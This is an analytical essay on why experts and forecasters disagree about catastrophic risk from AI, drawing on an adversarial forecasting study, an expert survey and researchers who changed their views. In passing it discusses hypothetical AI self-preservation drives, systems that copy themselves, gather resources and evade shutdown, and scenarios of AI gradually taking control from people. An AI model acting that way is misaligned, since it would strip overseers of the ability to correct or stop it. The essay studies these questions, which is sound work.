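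Only some of the causal and forecast disagreements are about capability. Ten optimistic speakers argued that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near term, which is a capability belief. Others argued that AI lacks dangerous drives because engineers design it, whereas evolution produced ours. Someone who holds the second view could expect superhuman AI next year and still not worry about it. Twelve speakers made the most common pessimistic argument, that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals that have no place for people. So these speakers disagree mostly about what will happen and why, but much of that disagreement is about whether people will stay in control.

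### Eight weeks with the other side

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, paid 22 people who disagreed about AI to spend eight weeks arguing with each other. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes what happened, and a version appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

The eleven sceptics had all put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in an earlier tournament. Nine were superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting events, mostly geopolitical ones less than two years away. The eleven worried participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. Rosenberg and colleagues expected this group to put the chance of catastrophe above 10%. They found its members through staff at Open Philanthropy, a foundation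 that funds AI safety work and paid for this study, and through the wider effective altruism community.

The participants were recruited for their extreme views, so the size of the gap doesn't show how divided experts are in general. The funding is a fair reason for suspicion, and the preparation was also uneven. The sceptics had to read *Most Important Century*, a series by Holden Karnofsky that argues for taking advanced AI seriously, and could question experts from DeepMind and Open Philanthropy. The median sceptic put in 80 hours, compared with 31 for the median worried participant, but the extra preparation did not convert the sceptics.

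Rosenberg and colleagues asked both groups how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. They defined this as extinction, or a collapse that keeps the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The worried group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

The debate did little to produce even this small convergence. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because politicians and the public had begun to take the risk seriously after GPT-4 came out. The extreme definition doesn't explain the gap. The worried group put the chance of AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years at 32%, and the sceptics put it at 1%.

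Misunderstanding is also an unlikely explanation. Every two weeks each participant had a call with an opponent and tried to summarise the opponent's view, and by the end both groups could describe the other side's best arguments fairly accurately. A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's own summary noticed that the sceptics, when listing the other side's best points, left out one worried participant's argument that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. That argument reverses the sceptics' favourite one, that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, because the two start from opposite assumptions about what happens by default.

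Such stubbornness is fairly normal. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports on 29 scholars who had completed similar projects in various fields. About 34% said that they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, 24% said that nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated.

### Progress in AI as a weak crux

The participants also searched for cruxes among events that might happen by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues selected a few dozen from about 250 ideas. Participants then estimated how likely each event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if that event happened.

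The question whose answer was expected to bring the groups closest together was whether METR, or a similar organisation, would find by the end of 2030 that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Knowing the answer was expected to close only about 5% of the gap. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated this using a typical pair of opponents, whom they call Blake and Yael. Blake put the chance of catastrophe at 0.2% and Yael at 22.9%. If METR found these abilities, Yael's estimate would rise to 30.5% and Blake's would hardly change, so the gap would widen. If METR hadn't found them by the deadline, Yael's estimate would fall to 19.4% and the gap would narrow.

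Part of the reason is that a person's estimate today should equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. A sceptic at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of rising to 1%, because 10% of 1% is 0.1%. Anyone with a very low estimate must therefore expect to keep it, however open-minded they are. The median sceptic would have raised their estimate tenfold, to 1%, if METR had found the dangerous abilities, but thought there was only a 1% chance that it would.

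Ordinary progress mattered even less. In both groups, the median member would not have changed their estimate if AI systems wrote published review articles and several of the most popular apps by 2030, or if American economic growth averaged 4% a year. The sceptics also didn't always expect less of AI than the worried group did. They gave it a lower chance of being able to write and deploy new AI software (2% against 10%), but a higher chance of solving novel mathematical problems by 2030 (20% against 10%). In the earlier tournament, superforecasters expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts expected it in 2030, but AI systems reached gold-medal scores in 2025.

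The two groups' estimates of the probability of catastrophe differed by a factor of about 200, but the groups agreed about some of the coming advances and didn't expect surprises in those advances to matter much. This fits poorly with the simplest version of the view that forecasts set priorities.

Their forecasts of economic growth show why. The worried group saw a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and the sceptics saw a 2% chance. When asked how such growth would affect the risk of catastrophe, ten participants said it would raise the risk, eight said it would lower it and four expected no change, and both groups were divided. AI that makes everyone rich is evidently both powerful and doing what people want, so a person who comes to expect AI this capable could reasonably become either more or less afraid.

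### 2045 or 2450

Both groups expected very capable AI this century. The sceptics saw a 90% chance, and the worried group 88%, that AI would outperform people at the thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues asked both groups when AI would replace humans as the main force that determines the future. The worried group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, with three of the eleven sceptics answering never.

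The sceptics had several reasons to expect such a delay. As with self-driving cars, AI might still fail at a few important tasks long after it had mastered the rest. Robots might develop more slowly than software, and an AI would need physical abilities to take control of physical resources. Companies or governments might decide not to use it. The sceptics saw a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, while the worried group saw a 4% chance. Narayanan and Kapoor make much the same argument when they distinguish what AI can do from how fast it spreads.

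The two dates may exaggerate the disagreement, because the question was ambiguous. The commenter Ryan pointed out that people who chose to follow the advice of trustworthy AI systems might count as displaced. Conversely, in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger allowed that the groups' agreement about powerful AI could be partly an illusion, since they may have pictured different things when they read the same definition.

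Participants also estimated the chance of a wider set of bad outcomes caused by AI: extinction, a halving of the human population, or a fall in average wellbeing to below 4 on a scale of 10. The table gives each group's median answers, so the columns don't add up to 100%.

| When the bad outcome happens | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
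| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

These numbers are guesses, and nobody can check a forecast for the year 3000. Still, they show that the sceptics mainly expected any disaster to come later, and weren't relying on a belief that people would always keep AI under control. Expecting disaster later could justify a different priority today.

Different estimates of the risk don't have to lead to different policies, though. One sceptic thought governments should respond in the same way to a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity as to a 25% chance, because both were "too damn high". In terms of the earlier break-even example, this person's threshold was below 1%, and most of the dispute between the two groups was about numbers above that threshold.

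### Which evidence and whose opinion

The two groups also had different worldviews. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, so the rapid extinction of humanity would be very unusual. The worried participants thought of the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived, and expected a more intelligent newcomer to be dangerous by default. They were also more willing to trust multi-step theoretical arguments, while the sceptics wanted evidence of AI actually doing something dangerous.

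This difference in standards may be sincere, or each side may have chosen the standard that suits its view. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether the worried participants trust long theoretical arguments on every subject or only on AI. If only on AI, they may be making an exception for an idea they are attached to. Another replied that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to rely on theory, since precedent supports the opposing view. Likewise, a sceptic who dismisses long arguments about AI but accepts equally long ones about trade or monetary policy would be making an exception.

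Of the possible events by 2030, the most informative for each group was a change of mind among people like themselves. The sceptics' estimate of the risk would have risen from 0.1% to 1% if the superforecasters from the earlier tournament came to put the chance of extinction at 5% or more. The worried group's estimate would have fallen from 25% to 6% if three out of five named safety researchers halved their own estimates. The researchers' change of mind would not have changed the median sceptic's estimate, and one sceptic explained that these researchers "seem to think very differently to me."

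A critic could take this answer as proof of group loyalty. People would also give it if they reasoned that when someone whose judgement they trust changes their mind, that person has probably learned something important. Rosenberg and colleagues think this more innocent explanation is more likely.

Rosenberg and colleagues list motivated reasoning among the possible reasons why so much careful debate achieved so little. One commenter suspected the worried side of it, because safety researchers would be among the most important people in history if they were right, while a superforecaster loses little by raising an estimate from 0.1% to 2%. Others answered that these superforecasters weren't neutral, since the organisers had picked them for their scepticism. The superforecasters had also put their low estimates on record the year before, and people like to be consistent.

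### AI as a tool or as an agent

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe.) The experts rated their agreement with nine statements about AI and their familiarity with eight technical terms, four from machine learning and four from AI safety.

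Field found that the answers formed two clusters. In one, AI is a controllable tool that will have no goals of its own and that people can always turn off, and the risk of catastrophe is overstated. In the other, advanced AI will become an uncontrollable agent with a drive to preserve itself, and technical researchers should worry about catastrophe. The clusters are made up of statements, and many of the experts don't fit neatly into either. For example, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both. The links within a cluster can also be weak. Field counted two statements as connected if their correlation was at least 0.25, which can mean that one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other.

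People's wishes also correlated with their beliefs. Those who wanted human-level AI soon tended to agree that people can always turn off a badly behaved system (3.4 on a scale of 5), while those who never wanted it tended to disagree (1.8). Wanting the technology gives people a motive to believe that the off switch works, but believing that it works also gives them less reason to oppose the technology. A survey that measures both at once can't separate these explanations.

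Many of the experts knew little about AI safety. Only 21% had a fair or good knowledge of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like resources and their own survival, while 63% had never come across the term or had only heard it mentioned. Those who knew the safety terms were more worried. Among experts familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism about AI safety may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it.

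That may be true of some people, but cause and effect could also be reversed. Someone who thinks the danger is imaginary has little reason to read about it, just as most people who don't believe in astrology couldn't explain a birth chart.

The mix of respondents could also produce the gap by itself. Suppose 10 of 100 respondents are safety researchers, who all know the term and all doubt the off switch. Of the other 90, 10 know the term, and 40% trust the off switch whether or not they know the term. Then 20% of the people who know the term trust the off switch (4 of 20), compared with 40% of those who don't (32 of 80). This is close to what Field found, even though learning the term changed nobody's mind in the example. About 9% of the real respondents were safety researchers, and most of them came from the fellowship programme that paid for the survey.

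People can also have an idea without knowing the term for it. Half of the respondents agreed that advanced AI would develop a drive to preserve itself, although most of them barely knew the name for it.

Field tried to change respondents' minds by having them read one of four short texts, including a warning by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and an ordinary news article from WIRED, and then rate the statements again. Their worries grew slightly, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Only 87 people remained by then, about 22 per text, so the survey could have detected only a large effect. Five minutes of reading also gives people far less knowledge than familiarity with a subject does.

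The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration are better evidence on this point. They read far more, questioned experts for hours and learned to state the other side's case, but their median estimate rose by 0.02 percentage points. Unfamiliarity doesn't explain why people who have studied the arguments remain unconvinced. This group was unusually sceptical, though, so unfamiliarity may still explain the doubts of a machine-learning researcher who has never thought about the subject.

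The same question applies to the safety camp. In Field's survey, the safety researchers were slightly less familiar with machine learning than their colleagues. Field did not ask any respondents about concepts from AI ethics. If safety researchers knew little about these concepts, an ethics researcher could just as easily conclude that they neglect present harms out of ignorance, and would face the same objections.

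### From the worried and the unworried to the two camps

All three studies compare people who fear a catastrophe with people who don't. The second group may include ethics researchers, but it also includes accelerationists, and most of the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration were forecasters with no particular stake in AI ethics. Field asked survey respondents about misconceptions concerning catastrophic risk. One answered that the most pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways", and another named slow damage to society from fake news and inequality. Both answers could have come from ethics researchers, but Field's categories were academia, industry and safety research, so it is unclear whether they did.

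Roytburg and Miller's analysis of conference papers does cover ethics researchers, but its data on what they work on and with whom is little evidence of when they expect AI to surpass people. Applying the results from superforecasters and podcast guests to the ethics camp therefore means assuming that its members doubt the danger for the same reasons. Some probably do, but others may accept the forecast and disagree about which problems should come first, and none of these studies would have identified them.

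Koçak and colleagues cite Rosenberg and colleagues' adversarial collaboration as independent support for their own finding that disputes about AI risk are mainly about causes and forecasts rather than morality. The support is weaker than they suggest, because participants spent most of their time estimating probabilities and a moral disagreement had few chances to show. Asking them to divide a budget between preventing extinction and compensating workers might have revealed more moral disagreement.

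The results consistently show that when people who are worried about AI and people who aren't explain their views, they disagree less about what AI can do now than about how quickly it will gain power, whether it will have dangerous goals and whether people will respond in time. Their arguments therefore depend heavily on expectations, but beliefs about capability are only one kind of expectation, and both sides often share them.

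The arguments people give may not be the reasons they hold their views. Koçak and colleagues say they study expressed reasoning, which may differ from the private reasoning behind an opinion, and they make no claim about why speakers argue as they do. Suppose an investor believes that AI will improve gradually because he dislikes regulation. If he stated that belief on a podcast, the models would record a forecast, just as they would for an engineer who reached the same belief by studying the evidence. If Kunda is right that motivated people need a case that would persuade a neutral observer, we should expect them to talk about causes and forecasts, because "I don't want to be regulated" would not persuade such an observer. So values could have a large influence even though only a small share of the disagreement is openly evaluative.

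The adversarial collaboration is a better test of whether beliefs drive priorities or rationalize them, because its participants wrote down in 2023 how they would respond to events that hadn't happened yet. The median sceptic said they would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1% if METR found that AI could copy itself, gather resources and evade shutdown. The median worried participant said they would lower theirs from 25% to about 23% if METR found no such thing by the end of 2030. A sceptic who stays at 0.1% after such a finding, or a worried participant who raises their estimate after years without one, would need to explain why they departed from what they wrote.

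## People who changed their views

A few prominent researchers have publicly changed their minds, and their dated statements make it possible to check whether their forecasts of AI capability or their priorities changed first. These cases are useful because most people never write down what would change their minds. People who changed only their forecasts or only their priorities are also useful to look at.

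### Bengio's forecast and his research

Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks. His concern with the social effects of AI began with problems that belong to the ethics camp. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he recalls that he worked on biases that could lead to discrimination, started the discussions behind the Montreal Declaration on responsible AI (2017–18), and led an international working group on responsible AI from 2020 to 2022.

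In 2019 Yoshua Bengio read a draft of *Human Compatible*, in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that people could lose control of machines more capable than themselves. Bengio understood the argument but carried on with his research. He thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away and would work so differently from existing systems that nobody could design safeguards for it yet.

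When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, he first looked for its failures, and found some. Within a month or two, its abilities impressed him more than its failures reassured him, and GPT-4 seemed even better at reasoning. He had spent over two years on a method for giving neural networks deliberate reasoning, so he knew of a possible way to close the remaining gap. He cut his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence.

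Bengio then signed the pause letter because of the "unexpected and rapid rise" of AI systems' abilities, as he described it to WNYC Studios. In late August 2023 he told TIME that he intended to start shifting his work to technical safety research. By July 2024 he was spending much of his research time on how to design systems that might be smarter than people but would behave well, according to TIME's profile *Yoshua Bengio*.

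A made-up example shows how a new date could have this effect. Suppose someone thinks human-level AI would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If they think such AI has a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years, the risk over that period is 1%. If they raise the chance of arrival to 90%, the risk becomes 9%, even though they haven't changed their mind about whether people could control the AI.

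Bengio's change of view is the best-documented case of a forecast changing a priority. He had known Russell's argument since 2019, but he changed course only after he came to expect advanced AI sooner. He says he decided to sign the letter before he read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody knows how to make an AI agent controllable. A critic could say that he took a side and then collected reasons for it, but it is also natural to read up on a danger that suddenly seems close.

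Bengio thinks his change of view involved more than a new forecast. He writes that before 2023 he was "somehow looking the other way" when it came to catastrophe. Researchers want to believe their work does good, he explains, and it is painful to think it might be greatly destructive, so they brush the thought aside or find comfort in reassuring arguments. If he is right about himself, his old belief that the danger was remote was partly motivated. His case therefore supports both accounts, since a commitment seems to have protected the old forecast until evidence overcame it, as Kunda's theory allows. He adds that biases probably still affect his thinking. He often thinks about his young grandchild, which could make him too worried now, just as professional pride may have made him too calm before.

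He kept his earlier concerns. He told TIME in 2024 that he had advocated on human rights issues in AI for much longer than he had talked about existential risk. He compared the two to adapting to climate change and preventing it. He also thinks they are connected, because a dictator surrounded by yes-men would probably handle an existential risk badly. So his list of priorities grew, but his time was limited, and more of it went to safety.

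Bengio doesn't claim to be certain, either. He recalls the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard, who disagreed in 1939 about what caution required when a nuclear chain reaction seemed possible but unlikely. Fermi wanted to play down the possibility, which he put at 10%, while Szilard wanted to assume it would happen and take precautions. Bengio takes Szilard's side on AI. Someone who took Fermi's side could accept Bengio's estimate of 5 to 20 years and still not sign the letter.

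### Hinton and Hofstadter

Long before Hinton changed his view, he said at a Royal Society meeting that he expected human-level AI "no sooner than 2070", according to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015). He also expected political systems to use it to terrorise people. When the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked why he did the research anyway, Hinton replied that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". He doubted that people could control such a machine, because less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones.

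In 2023 Hinton shortened his estimate from 30–50 years to 5–20 years, according to Analytics India Magazine. Brown reported in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that he left Google in May, partly because he was 75 and partly because he had changed his mind about how digital intelligence compares with human intelligence. One of his reasons, which Bengio found persuasive, was that computers can share what they have learned far faster than people, whose speech carries about 39 bits per second.

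His doubts about control hardly changed between 2015 and 2023. He said in Rothman's *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built*, published that November, that nobody knew how to prevent AI systems from ever wanting to take control. But the date he forecast moved decades closer over those years, and he began to warn the public. This fits the forecast-first view well, and the evidence is cleaner than in Bengio's case because a journalist wrote down the earlier opinion at the time.

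But in 2015 Hinton already expected governments to abuse the technology, and he kept building it because he enjoyed discovery. His beliefs about harm evidently didn't determine his work then. By 2023 he was at an age when he had little to lose by leaving a job. Under his old forecast, the machine would have arrived when he was about 122, so he had no personal reason to fear it. The new date gave him one, as well as changing his estimate of the risk.

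When Hinton still thought human-level AI was half a century away, he also made a forecast about one profession that was much too early. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recalls in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* that in 2016 he wanted hospitals to stop training radiologists because he expected AI to outperform them within five years. Ten years later, she writes, AI hasn't replaced any radiologists, and there is a shortage of them.

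Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), is harder to classify. He had thought machines would take hundreds of years to come anywhere near the human mind. In *Doug Hofstadter*, a 2023 interview with Kim, he said that part of him expected machines to eclipse people in five years and part of him in twenty. He called the collapse of his core beliefs "a very traumatic experience", and said that it depressed him and that he thought about it every day.

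Hofstadter's theory of meaning led him to this new view. He had long argued that symbols have meaning when they track things in the world consistently over time. The words in a sentence generator he wrote in the 1960s tracked nothing, because the program picked them at random. He thought ChatGPT's words mostly did track things, despite errors such as a "proof" that every number of the form 3*n* + 1 is odd. He therefore had to grant the system some meaning, and with it some ideas and some thinking. He was also astonished that a network in which signals travel in only one direction could do this, and concluded that he had been naive.

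Wishful thinking is an unlikely explanation for the change, since he said he hated the prospect of powerful AI. It is less clear whether his forecast or his fear came first. Computer systems had begun to worry him some 20 years earlier, and years before ChatGPT he told a room of Google engineers that AI terrified him. Both the fear and the forecast seem to have grown gradually.

He also didn't turn his new forecast into a programme of work. When Kim asked what people could learn from fire, an earlier frightening invention, he suggested caution, but added that we may already have set the forest alight and that he saw no way back. Someone who thinks nothing can be done has little reason to change their work, however soon they expect the danger. He kept one older concern. According to The Decoder's *"Gödel, Escher, Bach" author Douglas Hofstadter fears AI* (2023), he still thought it "a deep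 mistake" to treat systems without experience of the world as perfectly reliable authorities on it. He thought that if enough people made this mistake, it would undermine the idea of truth on which society depends.

### LeCun saw the same systems

LeCun has expertise similar to Hinton's and Bengio's, but he didn't join them. In a 2022 essay that Mitchell quotes, he and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote that a system trained on language alone "will never approximate human intelligence". A year later, in TIME's *Yann LeCun*, he admitted that language models had surprised him too, but he still said they were not the route to intelligent machines.

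LeCun gave TIME two reasons for disagreeing with Hinton. Hinton thought more highly of language models' intelligence than LeCun did, and was more optimistic that they could lead to human-level AI. Hinton also thought that a more intelligent entity would want to take over. LeCun replied that people and other hierarchical species want to dominate because evolution made them that way. He argued that orangutans are clever but have no desire to dominate because they aren't social animals. He thought engineers could build in objectives that a system could not violate, somewhat as laws restrain people.

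The second reason would remain even if LeCun accepted Hinton's date. In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he said there was "no question" that machines would one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains, after some conceptual breakthroughs. Even then, he expected people to give the orders, like a supervisor whose research group is smarter than they are. He and Hinton therefore agree about what AI will eventually be able to do, but only Hinton considers it a threat to human survival.

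LeCun has conceded some progress. The Korean news report *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) quotes him as saying in Seoul in October 2026 that current AI only reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated, except in mathematics and software development. The exception fits his theory, because he had told Manyika that a computer can check programs and mathematical proofs, which makes it easier to train a model to produce good ones. But at the same event he dismissed an AI takeover as science fiction. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) also reported that month that he remained entirely unworried.

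He also explains his original surprise by saying that text is relatively easy to predict, because the next word comes from a finite list, while nobody can list all the possible next frames of a video. This may be a real insight, or a way to keep an awkward result from changing the rest of his view. He was wrong about the timing, at least. TIME reported in 2023 that he expected the craze for language models to reach a dead end soon, but the models have kept improving for three years.

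LeCun has argued that researchers understand their models well enough to avoid large, unpleasant surprises. In *I interviewed the 'Godfather of AI' in 1983*, the journalist Wright (2026) replies that several important abilities emerged without anyone planning them. For example, on classic tests of whether someone can work out what another person is thinking, GPT-3 answered 40% of questions correctly and GPT-4 answered 95%. Wright thinks such surprises weaken LeCun's reassurances more generally. These surprises don't prove that AI will seek power, but they are a good reason to doubt that its makers can predict what it will do.

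LeCun's critics can also point to his interests. He told TIME that working at Meta "colors my opinion, to some extent". He has since founded AMI Labs, which is developing an alternative to language models and has raised over $1 billion, as Brown University (2026) reported. He benefits if investors agree that language models are a dead end. But he already held this opinion in 2022, before AMI Labs existed and while he worked at Meta, which was developing language models. The investment could help explain why he keeps his opinion, but it can't explain how he formed it. His job at Meta, however, gave him a reason to dismiss fears that might lead to regulation.

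### Critics who accept the progress

Mitchell argued on LeCun's side in the June 2023 debate about whether AI threatens human existence. In her June 2026 essay, she accepts that AI has become much more capable. She writes that AI systems have won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and helped people solve long-standing problems in mathematics and biology. She still denies that language models understand the world as humans do.

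Mitchell's main evidence is that AI systems have "jagged" intelligence: they can do brilliantly on one problem and fail on a similar one. She describes a study in which Apple researchers added irrelevant details to simple arithmetic problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, five of them a bit smaller than average. The kiwis' size doesn't affect the answer, which is 190, but all the models did substantially worse on problems with such details. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so the study is a poor guide to what AI can do now. But it isn't needed for Mitchell's broader point, that you can't tell from test scores how well a system will do real work.

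Her priorities are better ways to test AI, better metaphors for it, and a way for society to decide collectively what it should be used for. She thinks metaphors matter because people who see AI as a tool will want to regulate it like a car or a medical device, while people who see it as an agent that might go rogue will want to limit the computing power used to train it. In her view, people see AI as such an agent partly because chatbots call themselves "I". She thinks solving harder mathematics problems doesn't make a model any more of an agent, so she can accept the progress without fearing a takeover.

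The essay doesn't mention any past forecast of hers, so it can't show how far she has revised one. It does show that a critic can acknowledge very large gains in capability without adopting the safety camp's priorities. Similarly, Narayanan and Kapoor came to expect continued rapid progress but kept advocating a policy of resilience.

Bender and Gebru have also kept their priorities, and their published arguments give them reasons to do so. Bender holds that a system trained only on text has no access to meaning. If so, better output shows only that synthetic text has become more convincing.

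Gebru's objections mostly concern what it takes to build the systems and who controls them. Greater capability doesn't return artists' work, ensure proper pay for data workers or reduce the companies' power. She also argues for systems with defined tasks, because engineers can test them properly. By that argument, a more general system is worse engineering even if it is more capable.

These are coherent reasons to keep a priority, but they don't show that AI is incapable. Hofstadter and Bender each had a theory of meaning before ChatGPT, and Hofstadter's allowed a system's performance to count as evidence while Bender's mostly didn't. Bender and Gebru's arguments defend their position rather than record how they judged each new model. They could have raised their estimates of what AI can do without changing what they campaign for.

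### People who left the safety camp

Matthew Barnett came to expect advanced AI sooner but moved away from caution. In April 2022, he was a researcher active on the forums where the safety camp discusses AI. He and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu offered a bet that month in response to a claim that there was a greater than 30% chance of extremely dangerous AI within three to seven years. According to *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, by November Barnett expected to lose. He conceded in March 2023, and Besiroglu conceded in December.

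Barnett explained his new forecast in late 2022, in the post *Updating my AI timelines*. His median date for transformative AI, which he defined as making the world economy grow by more than 30% in a year, was now 2047, and his single most likely date was around 2035. He gave several reasons:

- ChatGPT had convinced him that reasoning reliably over many steps was less of an obstacle for language models than he had thought.
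- A statistical model he had built gave a median of 2037.
- Companies might soon spend $10 billion to $100 billion on training.
- He now expected regulation to delay AI by 3 to 10 years, not 20.
- Almost everyone else was shortening their estimates too.

Barnett did not move in the same direction as Bengio, though he should have if the date alone set priorities. In an April 2024 entry in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, a forum thread he had started in 2020, he explained why he was more optimistic than most effective altruists and less inclined to support heavy regulation. He still expected AI to become smarter than people. But he thought no single system would be able to overthrow the world's governments, and that AI systems with their own goals would mostly pursue them by working, trading and seeking legal rights. He took GPT-4's good behaviour as evidence that later systems would be easier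 to align than many people feared.

Barnett's values also differed from the safety camp's. He gave extra weight to people alive now, who might benefit if AI cured ageing, and thought it arbitrary to prefer human values to those of a conscious AI. The following year he and Besiroglu helped found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy.

In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) says he would delay AI by one year to cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not by ten years to cut it by one point. He estimates that nearly a billion people whom AI-driven medicine might have saved would die during a ten-year delay, or roughly 100 million a year. Cutting the risk of extinction by one point would save an expected 80 million of the world's 8 billion people. If only these lives count, a year's delay is worthwhile when it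 cuts the risk by more than about 1.25 points.

Barnett thinks the real reduction would be far smaller. He considers extinction very unlikely, and he argues that aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia became safe because people used them, found the problems and fixed them. He also points out that an AI capable of killing everyone would have to be able to cure many diseases. His high expectations of AI therefore strengthen his case for building it quickly. Someone in the safety camp could accept every number in his calculation except the size of the reduction and reach the opposite conclusion.

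A prominent effective altruist called him a "sellout and traitor" for co-founding the company. His April 2024 forum post is evidence against the idea that the company changed his mind, because he wrote it about a year before the launch. But he may have co-founded the company because it suited his views, and it now gives him a reason to keep them.

The legal scholar Kevin Frazier changed his priorities without reporting any change in his forecast. In *True Confessions of an AI Flip Flopper*, he writes that a few years ago he would have agreed that the most important task was to reduce the low probability of a catastrophe. Now he worries most that people will miss the benefits of AI. He wrote this while Congress was considering a ten-year moratorium on many state AI laws, and he supported preventing states from adopting strict safety measures.

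Frazier mentions three causes for his change of view. He learned about useful applications, such as a tool that helped neurosurgeons restore a paralysed woman's voice. He read research suggesting that the first country to spread a technology gains more than the country that invents it. And he came to think that lawyers had obstructed housing and public transport, and might do the same to AI. None of these involves a lower estimate of what AI can do, and he had always considered catastrophe improbable. He seems to place more value than before on the benefits people would lose to regulation. In the earlier break-even example, this would raise his threshold for giving priority to catastrophic risk without changing the probability he assigns to it.

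### Why such stories are weak evidence

Only some of these people put their earlier view on record before they changed it. A magazine printed Hinton's 2070 forecast in 2015, Barnett's bet has a date, and Hofstadter had publicly criticised GPT-2 and GPT-3 before he changed his mind. The accounts of what Bengio and Frazier used to think come from after they changed theirs. They may remember correctly, but people who change sides can easily remember their old view as more extreme, or their reasons for leaving it as clearer, than they were.

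Two accounts of Bengio's first weeks with ChatGPT differ in emphasis. TIME reported that he had a "visceral" reaction when he encountered it and then needed months to adjust. By his own account, he began by looking for its failures and grew impressed later. These could both be true, but it matters whether he became alarmed before or after he revised his estimate of AI capability.

Barnett has also had to reinterpret an earlier statement. In a 2023 comment, he described a scenario in which AI gradually gains control, stops obeying people and disempowers or kills them, and he called it somewhat likely and very bad. When a critic later quoted this against him, he replied that he still largely agreed with it but should have distinguished violent takeovers from peaceful ones, which he thought would probably be good. He may have meant exactly that in 2023, but someone whose values had since shifted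 could also sincerely remember an old opinion this way.

Journalists can make a change of mind look sharper than it was. In May 2023 a BBC headline said Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work, but he says he never told anyone that. TIME originally dated his speaking out to May 2023, then corrected the date to March. The two-month error is serious because he revised his forecast, signed a letter and rethought his research within about half a year.

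People who change their minds also get more attention than people who don't. Suppose ChatGPT worried 10 researchers out of 100 and not the other 90. If journalists profiled eight of the 10 but only nine of the 90, readers would think nearly half the field had changed its mind. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, is one of the less visible people whose views didn't change. He was already objecting to the term "artificial intelligence" in 2019. In *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, an interview with Cerf (2026), he still called superintelligence a science-fiction term and preferred to study AI as an economic and social phenomenon.

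The people who changed their views also influenced one another. Bengio says that he and Hinton reached similar conclusions without talking to each other, but he later drew on one of Hinton's lectures. Hofstadter had seen an interview in which Hinton expressed regret about his life's work. Barnett counted other people's shorter forecasts as a reason to shorten his own, after allowing for a bandwagon effect. Changes of mind that follow exposure to the same chatbot and the same colleagues are much weaker evidence than independent ones.

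A new job or role can also come with a new opinion, and then it is hard to tell which led to the other. Hinton could speak more freely about AI once he had left Google. Barnett has a company, and Frazier holds a fellowship in AI innovation. Even people who resign in protest may give up less than they seem to. Jordan complained to Cerf that young researchers who leave AI companies attract attention and feel virtuous, and that they already have their stock options. Bengio's case is less open to this objection, because he was a professor in Montreal before and after he changed his mind. He did gain a prominent role as chair of an international scientific report on AI safety, but that was in November 2023, eight months after the pause letter.

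## Whether AI progress since 2023 changed anyone's priorities

Surveys of whole groups are a better test of whether beliefs about AI capability drive priorities than stories about famous converts, because they include people whose priorities stayed the same. Since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, forecasters, AI researchers, campaigners and politicians have all watched AI do better than most people predicted. If forecasts set priorities, such a long run of surprises should have changed both the forecasts and the priorities. This is not a controlled test, however, because a lot besides AI capability changed in those years.

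### Results that beat the forecasts

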